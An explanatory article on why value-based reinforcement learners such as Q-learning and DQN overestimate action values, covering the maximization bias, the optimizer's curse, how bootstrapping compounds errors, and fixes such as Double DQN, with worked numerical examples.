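# Overestimation bias and extrapolation error: how reinforcement learners come to expect too much

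## What does a value-learning agent estimate, and in what sense is the estimate a belief?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Many of these agents estimate how much reward each action will bring in the long run and take the action with the highest estimate. Suppose such an agent faces two doors and estimates a reward of 10 for the right door and 5 for the left. It repeatedly goes right and collects 6 on average, which is 4 less than it expected. In several widely used algorithms, the learning rule itself biases the estimates upwards, so the errors don't cancel out. Since the early 1990s, researchers have studied how this bias arises, what harm it does and how to reduce it. Whether a far more capable agent with a similar learning rule would form overconfident beliefs about the world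 is a newer and less settled question, and the answer depends a good deal on what we mean by a belief.

### States, actions, rewards and returns

A state is the situation the agent is in, such as its position in a building or the picture on a game screen, and an action is anything it can do there. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number. A transition probability is the chance of moving to a particular next state, given the current state and action. States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards make up a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of the agent's task.

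An agent that only went after the next reward would do badly at most tasks. What it tries to maximize is the return, the sum of all rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. In an example from the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. This gives the agent a slight incentive to reach the reward sooner.

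The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions. The action value, or Q-value, written Q(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. An action's value therefore depends on the policy that follows it. Suppose the right door leads to a prize of 12 half the time and to an empty room otherwise. Ignoring discounting, opening it is worth 6 if the agent gives up at the empty room, and 8.5 if the agent instead turns back and takes the left door, which is worth 5.

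### Learning the values

The agent does not know the transition probabilities, so it has to learn action values from experience. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, does this with a table that has one entry for each pair of state and action. Each time the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′, the algorithm changes one entry:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

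The target is r + γ max Q(s′,a′), which is the reward just received plus the highest estimated value of any action in the next state, discounted by γ. The learning rate η (eta) sets how far the old entry moves towards the target.

Suppose a corridor leads to the two doors. The table holds 4 for walking down the corridor, the walk pays a reward of 1, γ is 0.9 and η is 0.5. The entries for the doors are 10 and 5, so the target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. The target is 6 above the old entry, and the update closes half that gap, so the new entry is 7. If the entry for the right door were 6 instead of 10, matching what the agent really earns there, the target would be 6.4 and the new entry 5.2. The corridor's entry is now too high, even though the agent has not opened a door on this walk.

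Bootstrapping means moving one value estimate towards a target that contains another estimate. The alternative, Monte Carlo estimation, moves the estimate towards the sum of the rewards from a finished episode. That sum contains no estimates, but it varies widely between episodes, and the agent learns nothing until the episode ends. Bootstrapping lets values, and any errors in them, spread backwards one step at a time. *Reinforcement Learning* shows how values spread in a row of five positions where only the last gives a reward, of 1, with γ at 0.9 and η at 1. The first episode to reach the goal gives the final step a value of 1. The step before it gets 0.9 in the next episode, and the step before that gets 0.81 in the episode after.

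A game screen has more possible states than any agent could visit, so a neural network replaces the table, an approach called function approximation. The network takes the state as input and outputs a value for each action, and training adjusts its weights to move the outputs towards the targets. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, trained networks of about 1.5 million weights on Atari 2600 games, with the last four frames of the screen as input. All states share those weights, so an update for one state alters the values of others, including states the agent has never seen. Learning at this scale depends on that sharing, but the sharing also removes the guarantee that the values converge. *Reinforcement Learning* describes an extreme case with seven states and no rewards, where every true value is zero. If an agent bootstraps there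 with a simple linear approximator and learns about one policy from data produced by another, its weights can grow without limit.

The deep Q-network (DQN), the algorithm behind the Atari agents, uses two devices to reduce this kind of instability. A replay buffer stores past transitions (state, action, reward and next state), and the network trains on random samples from it. The network can therefore learn from each transition many times, and its training samples don't all come from adjacent moments of play. A target network, which is a frozen copy of the value network refreshed only periodically, supplies the max Q(s′,a′) in the target so that the target doesn't move with every update.

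Taking the maximum is easy when there are only a few actions, but hard when an action is a set of motor forces that can take any value in a range. Actor-critic methods avoid this problem by learning two functions, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates their value. Training shifts the actor towards actions with higher estimated values. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026), the critic's estimate replaces running the policy for many steps to measure its return. This saves a lot of time, but the actor improves only as far as the critic's estimates are accurate.

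An agent can learn online, by acting in its environment, or offline, from a fixed dataset such as the logs of an existing system. An online agent that overestimates the value of an action will try it, get less reward than it expected and lower the estimate. An offline agent cannot test its estimates this way, so its values for actions that rarely appear in the data can stay badly wrong, a problem called extrapolation error.

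### Measuring overestimation

Overestimation is the predicted value minus the return that the agent's own policy achieves, regardless of what the best possible policy would achieve. For the right door, it is 10 − 6 = 4. An estimate of 8 would be 2 too high for the agent that gives up at the empty room, but 0.5 too low for the agent that turns back. The right door yields either 12 or nothing, so no single run returns the correct value of 6, and only an average over many runs can show whether an estimate is biased.

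One can measure overestimation by recording the agent's predictions, running its policy and comparing the predictions with the actual returns. Van Hasselt and colleagues did this for six Atari games. At intervals during training, they averaged the network's value estimates over 125,000 steps of play. After training, they ran the best policies and averaged the actual discounted return from each visited state. For an unbiased learner, the two averages would match at the end of training. DQN's final predictions were consistently higher than the actual returns, and in some games vastly higher.

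In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) tracked the gap throughout training. They used an actor-critic method called DDPG on two simulated robots, a hopper and a walker. They compared the critic's estimate, averaged over 10,000 states, with the average discounted return from 1,000 episodes in which the robot followed its current policy, starting from states in the replay buffer. The critic clearly overestimated. This comparison is more exact than the one in the Atari plots because it pairs each estimate with the policy the critic was evaluating at the time. The Atari plots have one reference line per game, from the best policy, so their comparison is fair only at the end of training.

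Studies measure overestimation differently. *QSIM* (2026), a study of teams of agents in the video game StarCraft, uses predicted value minus actual discounted return, as above. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) instead uses the difference between two learning targets, one that includes the critic's random error and one computed from the critic's average estimate. This difference isolates the inflation that uncertainty adds at each update, but it can be zero even when the average estimate is far above the policy's actual return, so numbers from the two studies are not directly comparable.

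### Three senses of belief

When we say the agent believes the right door is worth 10, we literally mean only that a table stores that number or a network outputs it. But the number is a prediction that guides what the agent does, and experience can show it to be wrong. Some researchers would call that knowledge. *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)* (2021) proposes that all knowledge reduces to predictions. On this view, saying that your keys are in your pocket conveys a high estimated probability of feeling them there if you reach in. *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (2019) is more cautious and says it is unclear to what extent predictions count as knowledge.

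Even on the generous view, a value estimate predicts only discounted reward, and in general it is not a probability. In the row of five positions, the first step towards the goal has a value of 0.81 rather than 1 because the reward is discounted, even though an agent that keeps going is certain to reach the goal.

We can also ask what environment would make the estimates correct. An estimate of 10 for the right door would be correct if the prize of 12 were there five times in six, or if the prize were 20 and the odds even, so the estimate alone does not determine the environment. The Bellman equation links values to an environment by setting the value of an action equal to the expected reward plus the discounted average value of the next states, weighted by their transition probabilities. Q-learning takes the environment as given and searches for values that satisfy the equation. In *Inverting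 the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) instead hold the values fixed and search for transition probabilities. They regard any set of probabilities that satisfies the equation as one possible "subjective belief" of the agent about its environment.

They treat the rewards as known, which rules out the prize of 20. A derivation by Fujimoto and colleagues suggests the opposite reading, in which the transitions stay fixed and the rewards change. If a critic's values do not quite satisfy the Bellman equation, each value equals the expected return in a world where the leftover errors have shifted the rewards. So the same overestimate can be read as a belief in better odds or in larger prizes.

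Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, works out the simplest case, in which every action leads to one definite next state. Subtracting the reward from the action's value and dividing by γ gives the value of the next state, which can then be identified by finding the state with that value. In the row of five, the step with value 0.9 gives no reward, so it must lead to a state with value 1, and only the position beside the goal has that value. The method fails when two states have equal values, such as two cells of a maze at the same distance from the exit.

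Training on several goals makes an agent's values more informative about the environment's transitions, because states with the same value for one goal may have different values for another. When transitions are random, the guarantee that Letcher and colleagues prove for arbitrary finite environments requires at least as many goals as states. Behaviour gives less information about the transitions than values do. Batra (2026) proves in *From Optimal Actions to World Models* that even the optimal actions for every possible reward on states and actions do not determine the transition probabilities. Some value estimates are too high for any environment with the given rewards. For example, if no reward exceeds 1 and γ is 0.9, no return can exceed 10, so an estimate of 12 must be wrong.

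A value estimate is different from a probability that the agent states. A language model, for example, can give a percentage when asked how likely it is to finish a task. Calibration is the agreement between such percentages and how often the predicted events happen, and an overconfident agent states higher chances of success than its record supports. A plain Q-learner states no probabilities, because its table has no entry for the chance of an event such as finding a room empty. Other agents do store probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning* describes agents with a belief state, a probability distribution that they update by Bayes' rule. Such an agent might start by treating every payout rate for a slot machine as equally likely, see the machine pay out once, and put the chance of another payout at two in three.

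Each of these senses needs its own test. Running the policy shows whether a value is too high. Checking whether the implied world is wrong requires extracting its transition probabilities and comparing them with the real ones. Checking calibration requires many stated probabilities and a count of how often the predicted events happened. An agent can pass one test and fail another. For example, it could correctly report that the room behind the right door is empty half the time, while a separate value network still assigns the door a value of 10.

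Letcher and colleagues found such a split in a simulated two-jointed arm that had learned to reach four goals. The arm's values were only roughly right, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the transitions they extracted from those values had an error of only 0.00012. An agent's values can therefore be inaccurate even when the transitions they imply are accurate. Because the study counted errors in both directions, we can't infer from it how consistent overestimation would affect those transitions.

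In one special case, a value is also a probability. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (2024) defines the action value of a reasoning step as the probability of reaching the correct final answer. If the estimates average 0.8 on steps from which the policy succeeds 60 percent of the time, they are on average 0.2 too high as values and badly calibrated as probabilities. But these estimates are scores for reasoning steps, and the same language model might write 60 or 95 percent when asked how confident it is. Testing whether those written answers are overconfident would require collecting them and comparing them with how often the model is correct.

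## Why does picking the highest estimate make an agent expect too much?

Suppose both doors are really worth 6, and the agent's estimate for each is either 4 too high or 4 too low, independently and with equal chance. Each estimate averages 6, so neither is biased. The four equally likely pairs of estimates are 10 and 10, 10 and 2, 2 and 10, and 2 and 2. An agent that picks the door with the higher estimate expects 10 in three of these cases and 2 in the other, so on average it expects 8 but gets 6. It expects too much because a door is more likely to be picked when its error is positive.

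The same thing happens with any number of actions and any kind of error. Write Q̂(a) for the agent's estimate of action a, and E for the average over all the errors it might have made. The highest estimate is always at least as high as the estimate for any particular action, so its average is at least as high as that action's average. This holds for every action, including the one with the highest average, which gives

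E[max Q̂(a)] ≥ max E[Q̂(a)]

The left side is the value the agent expects, on average, when it relies on its highest estimate. If the individual estimates are unbiased, the right side is the true value of the best action. For the doors, the two sides are 8 and 6. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) derives the inequality from Jensen's inequality, which applies because the maximum is a convex function. The two sides are equal only if the same action has the highest estimate every time, whatever the errors. Otherwise the left side is larger, and the difference is the maximization bias. Q-learning encounters this bias at every update because its target contains max Q(s′,a′).

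### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts have the same problem when they estimate the value of several projects and the client picks the one with the highest estimate. The simplest example in *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) has three alternatives, all worth exactly zero, whose estimates have independent normal errors with mean zero and standard deviation one. The highest estimate is then the largest of three random draws, which averages 0.85 even though the chosen alternative is worth zero.

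The average overestimate grows in proportion to the size of the errors. If three doors are each worth 6 and the errors have a standard deviation of 4, the door with the highest estimate looks worth 6 + 0.85 × 4 = 9.4 on average. Smith and Winkler call this effect the optimizer's curse and recommend a Bayesian correction that combines each estimate with a prior estimate.

Picking the highest estimate can make an agent expect too much even when the options aren't equally good. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that, for any set of unbiased estimates, the average disappointment is at least zero, where disappointment is the chosen option's estimate minus its true value. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the best option's estimate, and its true value is no higher than the best option's true value. The disappointment is therefore at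 least as large as the error in the best option's estimate, which averages zero because the estimate is unbiased.

The maximization bias and the disappointment in the proof are easy to confuse. The maximization bias is the highest estimate minus the best option's true value, and it measures how inflated a Q-learning target is. The disappointment is this bias plus whatever value the client loses by picking a worse option. The two are the same when all the options have the same true value, and the disappointment is larger whenever the client sometimes picks a worse option.

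### What makes the bias large or small

With more actions, at least one of the errors is more likely to be large and positive. The table gives the average bias for actions that are all equally good. The figures for normal errors come from Smith and Winkler, except those for 8 and 32 actions, which come from Rawat.

| Number of equal actions | Normal errors, standard deviation 1 | Uniform errors between −1 and 1 |
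|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.82 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 0.94 |

The last column follows the formula (m−1)/(m+1), which van Hasselt and colleagues prove is the bias for m actions of equal value with independent errors spread evenly over [−1, 1]. The errors can be pictured as m random points on a line of length 2. They divide the line into m+1 gaps that are equal on average, so the highest point lies on average 2/(m+1) below the top end, at 1 − 2/(m+1) = (m−1)/(m+1).

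The formula goes back to Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*. They assumed independent errors spread evenly between −ε and ε and showed that a single Q-learning update then overestimates, on average, by at most

γε(m−1)/(m+1)

The ε scales the errors, and the γ appears because the target discounts the next state's value. The average overestimate reaches this bound when all the actions in the next state are equally good, and falls to zero when the best action is so far ahead that errors can't make another action look better. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected the bias to come close to the bound in robot navigation, where many movements lead to about equally good places, and to be much smaller in board games, where few moves are good.

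Uniform errors can't exceed 1, so their bias levels off as the number of actions grows. Normal errors have no upper limit, so their bias keeps growing, though slowly. *QSIM* shows that with M equally good actions and a standard deviation of σ, the bias is at most σ√(2 ln M). This growth still matters for teams, because each added agent multiplies the number of joint actions. If each agent has ten actions, the bound is 2.1σ for one agent and 4.8σ for five, which have 100,000 joint actions.

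When one action is better than the rest, the bias depends on how large its lead is relative to the errors. Rawat simulated eight actions, one better than the others by 1. When the errors had a standard deviation of 1, the bias was 0.67, about half of what it is for equal actions. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the bias was only 0.0016, because the best action almost always had the highest estimate. A lead of one standard deviation helps less when there are many competitors, and with 32 actions the bias was 1.16. In a small decision process, *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) found that the bias in learned values also rose with the noise and fell as the rewards for the competing actions moved apart.

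Expected disappointment shrinks more slowly than this as the gaps between options grow. Smith and Winkler also took three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, with errors of standard deviation 1. Their 2006 paper wrongly gave the expected disappointment as 0.22 for Δ = 1 and 0.05 for Δ = 2, and their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced these figures with 0.54 and 0.21. The original figures match the maximization bias, which compares the highest estimate with the true value of the best option instead of the chosen one. Even at Δ = 2, where the client picks the best option 92 percent of the time, the chosen option's true value falls short of its estimate by an average of about a fifth of a standard deviation.

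### The source of the errors doesn't matter

All these figures assume independent errors, but real errors are often related. Two plans for developing an oil field, for example, may use the same estimate of how much oil there is. Smith and Winkler point out that such shared errors reduce the disappointment. If one misjudgement raises or lowers the estimates for both doors together, the agent sees either 10 and 10 or 2 and 2, and expects 6 on average, which is correct. If instead one estimate is always too high when the other is too low, the agent sees a 10 every time and always expects 4 too much.

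Van Hasselt and colleagues found a way to do without independence altogether. Their Theorem 1 is about a single fixed set of estimates, so it needs no probabilities. Take a state with m ≥ 2 actions that all have the same true value V. Suppose the errors of the m estimates add up to zero, and let C be the average of their squares, with C greater than zero. Then

max Q̂(a) ≥ V + √(C/(m−1))

Suppose four actions have the same true value and their estimates have errors of 1, 1, 1 and −3. The errors add up to zero and their squares average 3, so by the theorem the highest estimate is at least √(3/3) = 1 too high, and here it is exactly 1 too high. Errors of 3, −1, −1 and −1 also add up to zero and have the same mean square, but they make the highest estimate 3 too high.

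The bound follows from considering any number t that is larger than every error. The errors add up to zero but are not all zero, so at most m−1 of them are positive, and those add up to less than (m−1)t. The negative errors must balance them, so their sizes also add up to less than (m−1)t. The squares of the positive errors therefore total less than (m−1)t², and the squares of the negative errors total less than (m−1)²t², which makes less than m(m−1)t² altogether. Since the squares total mC by definition, t² must be greater than C/(m−1). The largest error is therefore at least √(C/(m−1)).

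The bias typically grows with the number of actions, as the table shows, even though the bound gets smaller as m grows. The bound describes the most favourable arrangement of errors, in which all the estimates but one are slightly too high and the last is far too low. Random errors rarely fall that way.

The theorem is also consistent with the example of the two doors that share one misjudgement. Both errors are 4 or both are −4, so they don't add up to zero and the theorem doesn't apply. An error that all actions share moves every estimate equally, so it doesn't affect which action has the highest estimate. The bias comes from the part of the error that differs between actions, whether it is caused by random rewards, a network that can't represent the true values, or targets that keep changing during training.

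Van Hasselt and colleagues demonstrated this without any randomness. They took ten actions that all had the same true value in any given state, with that value varying smoothly from state to state. For each action, they fitted a polynomial to the exact true values at a set of sampled states, leaving out a different pair of neighbouring states each time. The ten curves differed where their samples differed, and the highest of them was above the true value in almost every state. Higher-degree polynomials passed through every sample but were less accurate between samples, and the overestimation got worse.

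### How bootstrapping compounds the bias

A single inflated target does limited damage. But bootstrapping passes the excess back to earlier states, where another maximum adds to it.

Suppose every state has four equally good actions and γ is 0.99. Each time the agent computes a target, the four estimates carry new, independent errors spread evenly over [−1, 1]. By the formula above, taking the highest adds 3/5 = 0.6 on average. If the values stored for some state are correct apart from these errors, the target for the state one step earlier is on average 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594 too high. One step before that, the target includes both this excess and another 0.6 from taking the highest, so it is 0.99 × (0.6 + 0.594) = 1.18 too high. Ten steps back the excess is 5.7, and a hundred steps back it is 37.7.

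If the task never ends, the overestimate δ settles at the level where one more step leaves it unchanged:

δ = γ(0.6 + δ), so δ = 0.594/0.01 = 59.4

This bias is 99 times that of a single maximum. Most of the increase comes from the discount factor, since the same calculation with γ at 0.9 gives a bias of only 5.4. Thrun and Schwartz use the same recursion for a path that leads to a goal, where the sum stops after a finite number of steps.

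Real agents usually overestimate by much less than this figure, because the calculation assumes the worst at every point. In most tasks, some states have one clearly best action, and taking the maximum there adds little bias. The actions in a state share most of a network's weights, so part of the error is the same for all of them and doesn't affect which estimate is highest. Episodes end, which limits how many steps the bias can build up over. The agent also averages over many targets, so its errors don't start afresh at each step, and with a table they shrink as data accumulate. For a simple task with k actions and normally distributed rewards, *ADDQ* (2025) gives a lower bound on Q-learning's expected overestimation after n episodes, of the order of σ√(k log k)/√n. Halving this bound takes four times as many episodes.

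The values in a table also have an upper limit. Lee, Hu and He (2021), in *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning*, use the fact that no entry can exceed the largest reward divided by 1 − γ, unless the table starts with larger entries. If no reward exceeds 1 and γ is 0.99, the limit is 100. A target built from entries of at most 100 is at most 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, so no update can raise an entry above 100. An action whose true value is 90 can therefore be overestimated by at most 10.

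Function approximators have no such protection, because updating the value of one state also changes the values of others. Thrun and Schwartz trained several kinds on a simulated robot that received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for a collision. No true value could exceed 1, but one approximator's learned values were often too high by 10 or more.

### Why the errors don't cancel out over time

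Lee and colleagues show that in tabular Q-learning, later experience doesn't, on average, cancel the upward push from taking the maximum. They compare Q-learning with an imaginary learner that sees the same data but builds its targets from the truly optimal action instead of the highest estimate. If that learner's errors average zero at the start, they average zero at every later step. Q-learning's targets are never lower than the imaginary learner's, because the highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the optimal action. So if the starting errors average zero, a Q-learner's expected error is never negative afterwards. This condition doesn't hold for a table that starts at zero in a task with positive rewards, because its starting values are too low.

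Positive errors can also last longer than negative ones. Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, works through an example with one state and two actions. Each action gives zero reward and leads back to the same state, so both true values are zero. The agent takes the first action nine times as often as the second, γ is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.05. The estimate for the first action starts at −20 and the estimate for the second at 1.

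The second entry is the maximum throughout, so it sets the target for both actions. The first entry moves towards 0.9 times the second, which is positive, and its own low value doesn't affect that target. If each update has its average effect, the first entry's error of −20 is gone after about 70 steps, and the entry then rises above zero. The second entry moves towards 0.9 times itself, so its high value keeps its target high, and it is updated only when the agent takes the rarer action. After the same 70 steps it has lost about 3 percent of its error, and losing half takes about 1,400 steps.

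Lee's general result compares upper bounds on how slowly the two kinds of error fade, and Lee does not claim that every task or run will show the difference. The example still illustrates how bootstrapping from imperfect estimates can produce what *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) calls "systematic overestimation that persists through training".

### When an actor does the selecting

Many actor-critic methods, such as DDPG, never compute a maximum over actions. DDPG's target uses the critic's value for the action the actor would choose in the next state. But the actor learned its choices from the critic, so the critic's errors still affect both which action is chosen and how it is valued, as they do in Q-learning.

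Fujimoto and colleagues turn this into a proof by comparing two small changes to the same actor. The actual change follows the critic's gradient, which is the direction in which the critic's estimate rises fastest. The ideal change is equally large but follows the gradient of the true value, which the agent doesn't know. If the step is small enough, the critic rates the actual change at least as highly as the ideal one, because the actual change took the steepest route up the critic's estimate. For the same reason, the ideal change is truly at least as good as the actual one. Suppose also that the critic doesn't underrate the ideal change, on average over states. Then

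critic's value of actual change ≥ critic's value of ideal change ≥ true value of ideal change ≥ true value of actual change

For example, the critic might rate the actual change at 10.2 and the ideal one at 10.1, while their true values are 9.9 and 10. The actor then adopts a policy that the critic overestimates by 0.3.

The middle inequality is an assumption, and it can fail if the critic's estimates are far too low. Unlike Theorem 1, the argument also gives no minimum size for the overestimate. The actor only moves uphill from its current action, so it may never reach the action with the largest positive error, and the bias from one update may be tiny.

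Fujimoto and colleagues worry more about what happens over many updates. The critic's next targets use the actions that the actor has just moved towards, so the overestimate enters those targets and can strengthen the actor's preference for the same actions. We would expect this process to produce overestimation like that which they measured on the hopper and the walker. But their measurements don't show how much of it came from the actor moving towards actions with high estimates and how much from errors the critic would have made with any actor.

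## When does expecting too much make an agent act worse?

Overestimation does no harm if it raises every value by the same amount, as van Hasselt and colleagues point out. Suppose the right door is worth 6 and the left door 5, but the agent's estimates are 10 and 9. Both estimates are 4 too high, but the agent still takes the better door. The agent acts worse only when the errors differ enough to give a worse action the highest estimate.

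Such differences can arise even when every update adds the same error. Thrun and Schwartz consider a path to a goal that pays a reward of 1, with no other rewards. Suppose γ is 0.9 and taking the highest estimate always adds 0.2. The last step ends the episode, so its target contains no maximum and its value is correctly 1. The step before it is estimated at 0.9 × (1 + 0.2) = 1.08 instead of 0.9. For an agent beside the goal, stepping back is then estimated at 0.9 × (1.08 + 0.2) = 1.15, so the agent prefers it to finishing.

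Thrun and Schwartz expect this failure whenever γ exceeds 1/(1+c), where c is the error that each maximum adds. This limit is 0.83 in the example. A lower γ avoids the problem near the goal, but it shrinks the differences between values far from the goal, so a small error there can reverse their order. For a path of 60 steps with five actions, they calculate that no γ works in the worst case if errors can exceed about 0.009. In their robot simulation, learning failed completely when γ reached 0.98.

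### Many noisy options against one good one

Errors also differ when the agent's estimates are more accurate for some options than for others. Suppose one door is worth 6 and the agent's estimate of it is exact. Ten other doors are worth 4 each, and the agent's estimates for them are unbiased, with independent normal errors of standard deviation 2. Each of these ten doors has a 16 percent chance of being estimated above 6, so there is an 82 percent chance that at least one of them is.

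The agent expects 7.2 on average but gets 4.4, although it could have had 6 every time. Of the 2.8 difference, 1.2 is maximization bias and 1.6 is lost reward. *Goodness estimate biaser* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes a similar case with ten precisely estimated plans and ten noisily estimated ones, where picking the highest estimate favours the noisy plans.

If the ten noisy doors were worth 8 instead of 4, the same preference would usually lead the agent to a better door. *Maxmin Q-learning* (Lan, Pan and colleagues, 2020) tested both possibilities in a very small environment. Each episode starts in state A, where going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left leads to state B, where each of eight actions ends the episode with a random reward between μ − 1 and μ + 1. The average reward μ is the same for all eight, so going left is better if μ is positive and worse if it is negative.

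With μ at 0.1, Q-learning found the best policy fastest. Double Q-learning, which tends to underestimate, undervalued B and settled on a worse policy. With μ at −0.1, Double Q-learning was fastest. Q-learning overestimated B, but this only slowed it down, and every algorithm reached the best policy in the end. Maxmin Q-learning, which learns from the lowest of several estimates, moved towards the best policy in both cases.

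Overestimating a region leads an agent to go there and learn its actual value, whereas an underestimate may keep the agent away and so never be corrected.

### The Atari test

DQN overestimated action values in all 49 Atari games that van Hasselt and colleagues tested, but the size of the overestimates and the harm they did varied widely. In Pong, the overestimate was slight and the agent played optimally. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, scores fell as the estimates grew enormously during training.

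That timing doesn't establish the cause, because bootstrapping with a neural network can make learning unstable for other reasons, and that instability could both raise the estimates and lower the scores. Van Hasselt and colleagues therefore compared DQN with Double DQN, in which one network picks the next action and an older copy estimates that action's value. They kept everything else the same, including settings that earlier researchers had tuned for DQN. Double DQN's estimates were much closer to its actual returns, and its learning was far more stable in both games.

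Double DQN also scored higher overall, with a median of 114.7 percent over the 49 games, against 93.5 percent for DQN. On this scale, random play scores 0 percent and a human player scores 100 percent. In a second test, the agents started from positions that a human expert had reached, which made memorised sequences of moves less useful. Double DQN's median in that test was 88.4 percent, against 47.5 percent for DQN.

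Because only the learning target differed, the comparison is good evidence that DQN's target hurt its performance. But in the first test, Double DQN scored higher than DQN in 30 games, lower in 18 and the same in one. In Centipede, the score fell from 63 percent with DQN to 21 percent with Double DQN.

Later results also show that less overestimation doesn't always mean better play. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that Double DQN still overestimates in 56 of 57 games. They trained agents with two value functions and varied how much the two shared. When the functions shared most of their layers, the agents beat Double DQN by 31 percent on an aggregate score. With two entirely separate networks, overestimation fell much further, often turning into underestimation, but the improvement over Double DQN was only 23 percent. Giving each separate network its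 own data reduced the estimates again and substantially lowered the scores. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that changes that reduce overestimation also affect how well the networks learn, which can outweigh the benefit of more accurate values.

*Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (2024) compared more than 60 design choices for actor-critic methods and found a strong negative correlation between overestimation and performance. This fits the Atari results. But a correlation across designs is weaker evidence that overestimation causes poor performance than a comparison that changes only the target, because a critic that learns badly for any reason could produce both high estimates and poor behaviour.

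### Learning rate and discount factor

The size of the bias also depends on settings that programmers choose before training. Wagenbach and Sabatelli (2022), in *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning*, trained agents on a grid of nine squares. Each step before the goal gave a reward of either 10 or −12, averaging −1, and reaching the goal gave 5. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, the best policy had an expected return of about 0.36 from the starting square.

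Q-learning with a decaying learning rate overestimated this value by 14.43. With the learning rate fixed at 0.05, the overestimate was 0.095. A low rate keeps any single lucky reward from moving an entry far, so each entry averages over many rewards and is less noisy. Lowering γ to 0.6 instead, which limits how far the bias compounds, cut the overestimate to 1.25. Each change also increased the reward the agent collected.

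A lower γ also changes the agent's objective. Wagenbach and Sabatelli warn that an agent with a low γ may not learn the best policy for the original task.

Their results for CartPole show that overestimation can have little effect on performance. The agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns 1 for each step, up to a maximum of 200. With γ at 0.999, the starting state is worth about 181 under the best policy, but DQN overestimated it by 1,459. Its estimate of about 1,640 was more than even an endless series of these rewards would be worth, which is 1,000. Yet the agent balanced the pole well. With γ at 0.97, the overestimate fell to 3.47, about a tenth of the true value, and the agent performed just as well.

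In blackjack, the harmful errors were underestimates. Double Q-learning underestimated its expected returns and played too defensively, standing when it should have drawn another card. It earned less than Q-learning with a fixed low learning rate, which overestimated slightly.

### Optimism on purpose

Some algorithms deliberately overrate actions that the agent has rarely tried. This approach, called optimism in the face of uncertainty, adds a larger bonus to more uncertain estimates. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the idea to Lai and Robbins in 1985.

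*Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a common form of the bonus, β/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has taken the action in that state and β sets the bonus's size. Suppose β is 4 and the agent's estimate for a door stays at 5. After one try, the bonus is 4, so the agent treats the door as worth 9. The bonus falls to 1 after 16 tries and 0.2 after 400. If another door has a known value of 6, the agent will try the uncertain door about 16 times and then switch to the other one.

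The maximization bias has no such schedule. It is part of the estimate itself, so the agent has no separate bonus to subtract and no count for judging how much of the estimate to doubt. The bias can be large where the agent has nothing left to learn, and bootstrapping carries it back even to states the agent has visited many times. Van Hasselt and colleagues describe the result as overoptimism "in the face of apparent certainty".

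The bias can still help by accident early in training, as it did in the environment with states A and B. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* tests a method that takes the maximum at first and gradually replaces it with the value of the action the policy actually takes. The early overestimation encouraged the agent to explore. Because the method then phased out the maximum, which causes the overestimation, the values later settled at the same level as those of SARSA, which never takes the maximum.

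### When experience corrects an overestimate

Exploration alone doesn't remove the bias, because *ADDQ* gives a lower bound on Q-learning's overestimation that holds for every rule that explores enough. But acting in the environment helps, because an agent tends to try the actions it overrates and then lowers its estimates for them.

*DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) calls this process corrective feedback. It works best in a bandit, a task in which each choice brings an immediate reward and doesn't affect later states.

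An agent is less likely to correct an underestimate, because it avoids options that look worse. Suppose one door gives a reward of 12 or 0 with equal chance, and the agent knows that another gives 5. It tries the uncertain door once, then always takes the door with the higher average so far. If the first try gives 12, the agent comes back and its estimate falls towards 6. If the first try gives 0, the agent never returns and the estimate stays at 0. Over many such agents, the estimate eventually averages at most 3, although the door's true average is 6. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) proves that estimates are too low on average, or at best unbiased, under fairly general rules for favouring the option that looks best.

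That result is about a fixed option at a fixed time. The option that looks best at the end can still look too good, as shown in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019). Sampling promising options more often biases their estimates downward, but picking the highest estimate afterwards favors options with lucky samples and biases the reported value upward, so the net bias can go either way. Shin and colleagues prove that the chosen option's estimate is too high on average for one algorithm that stops once it has identified a best option.

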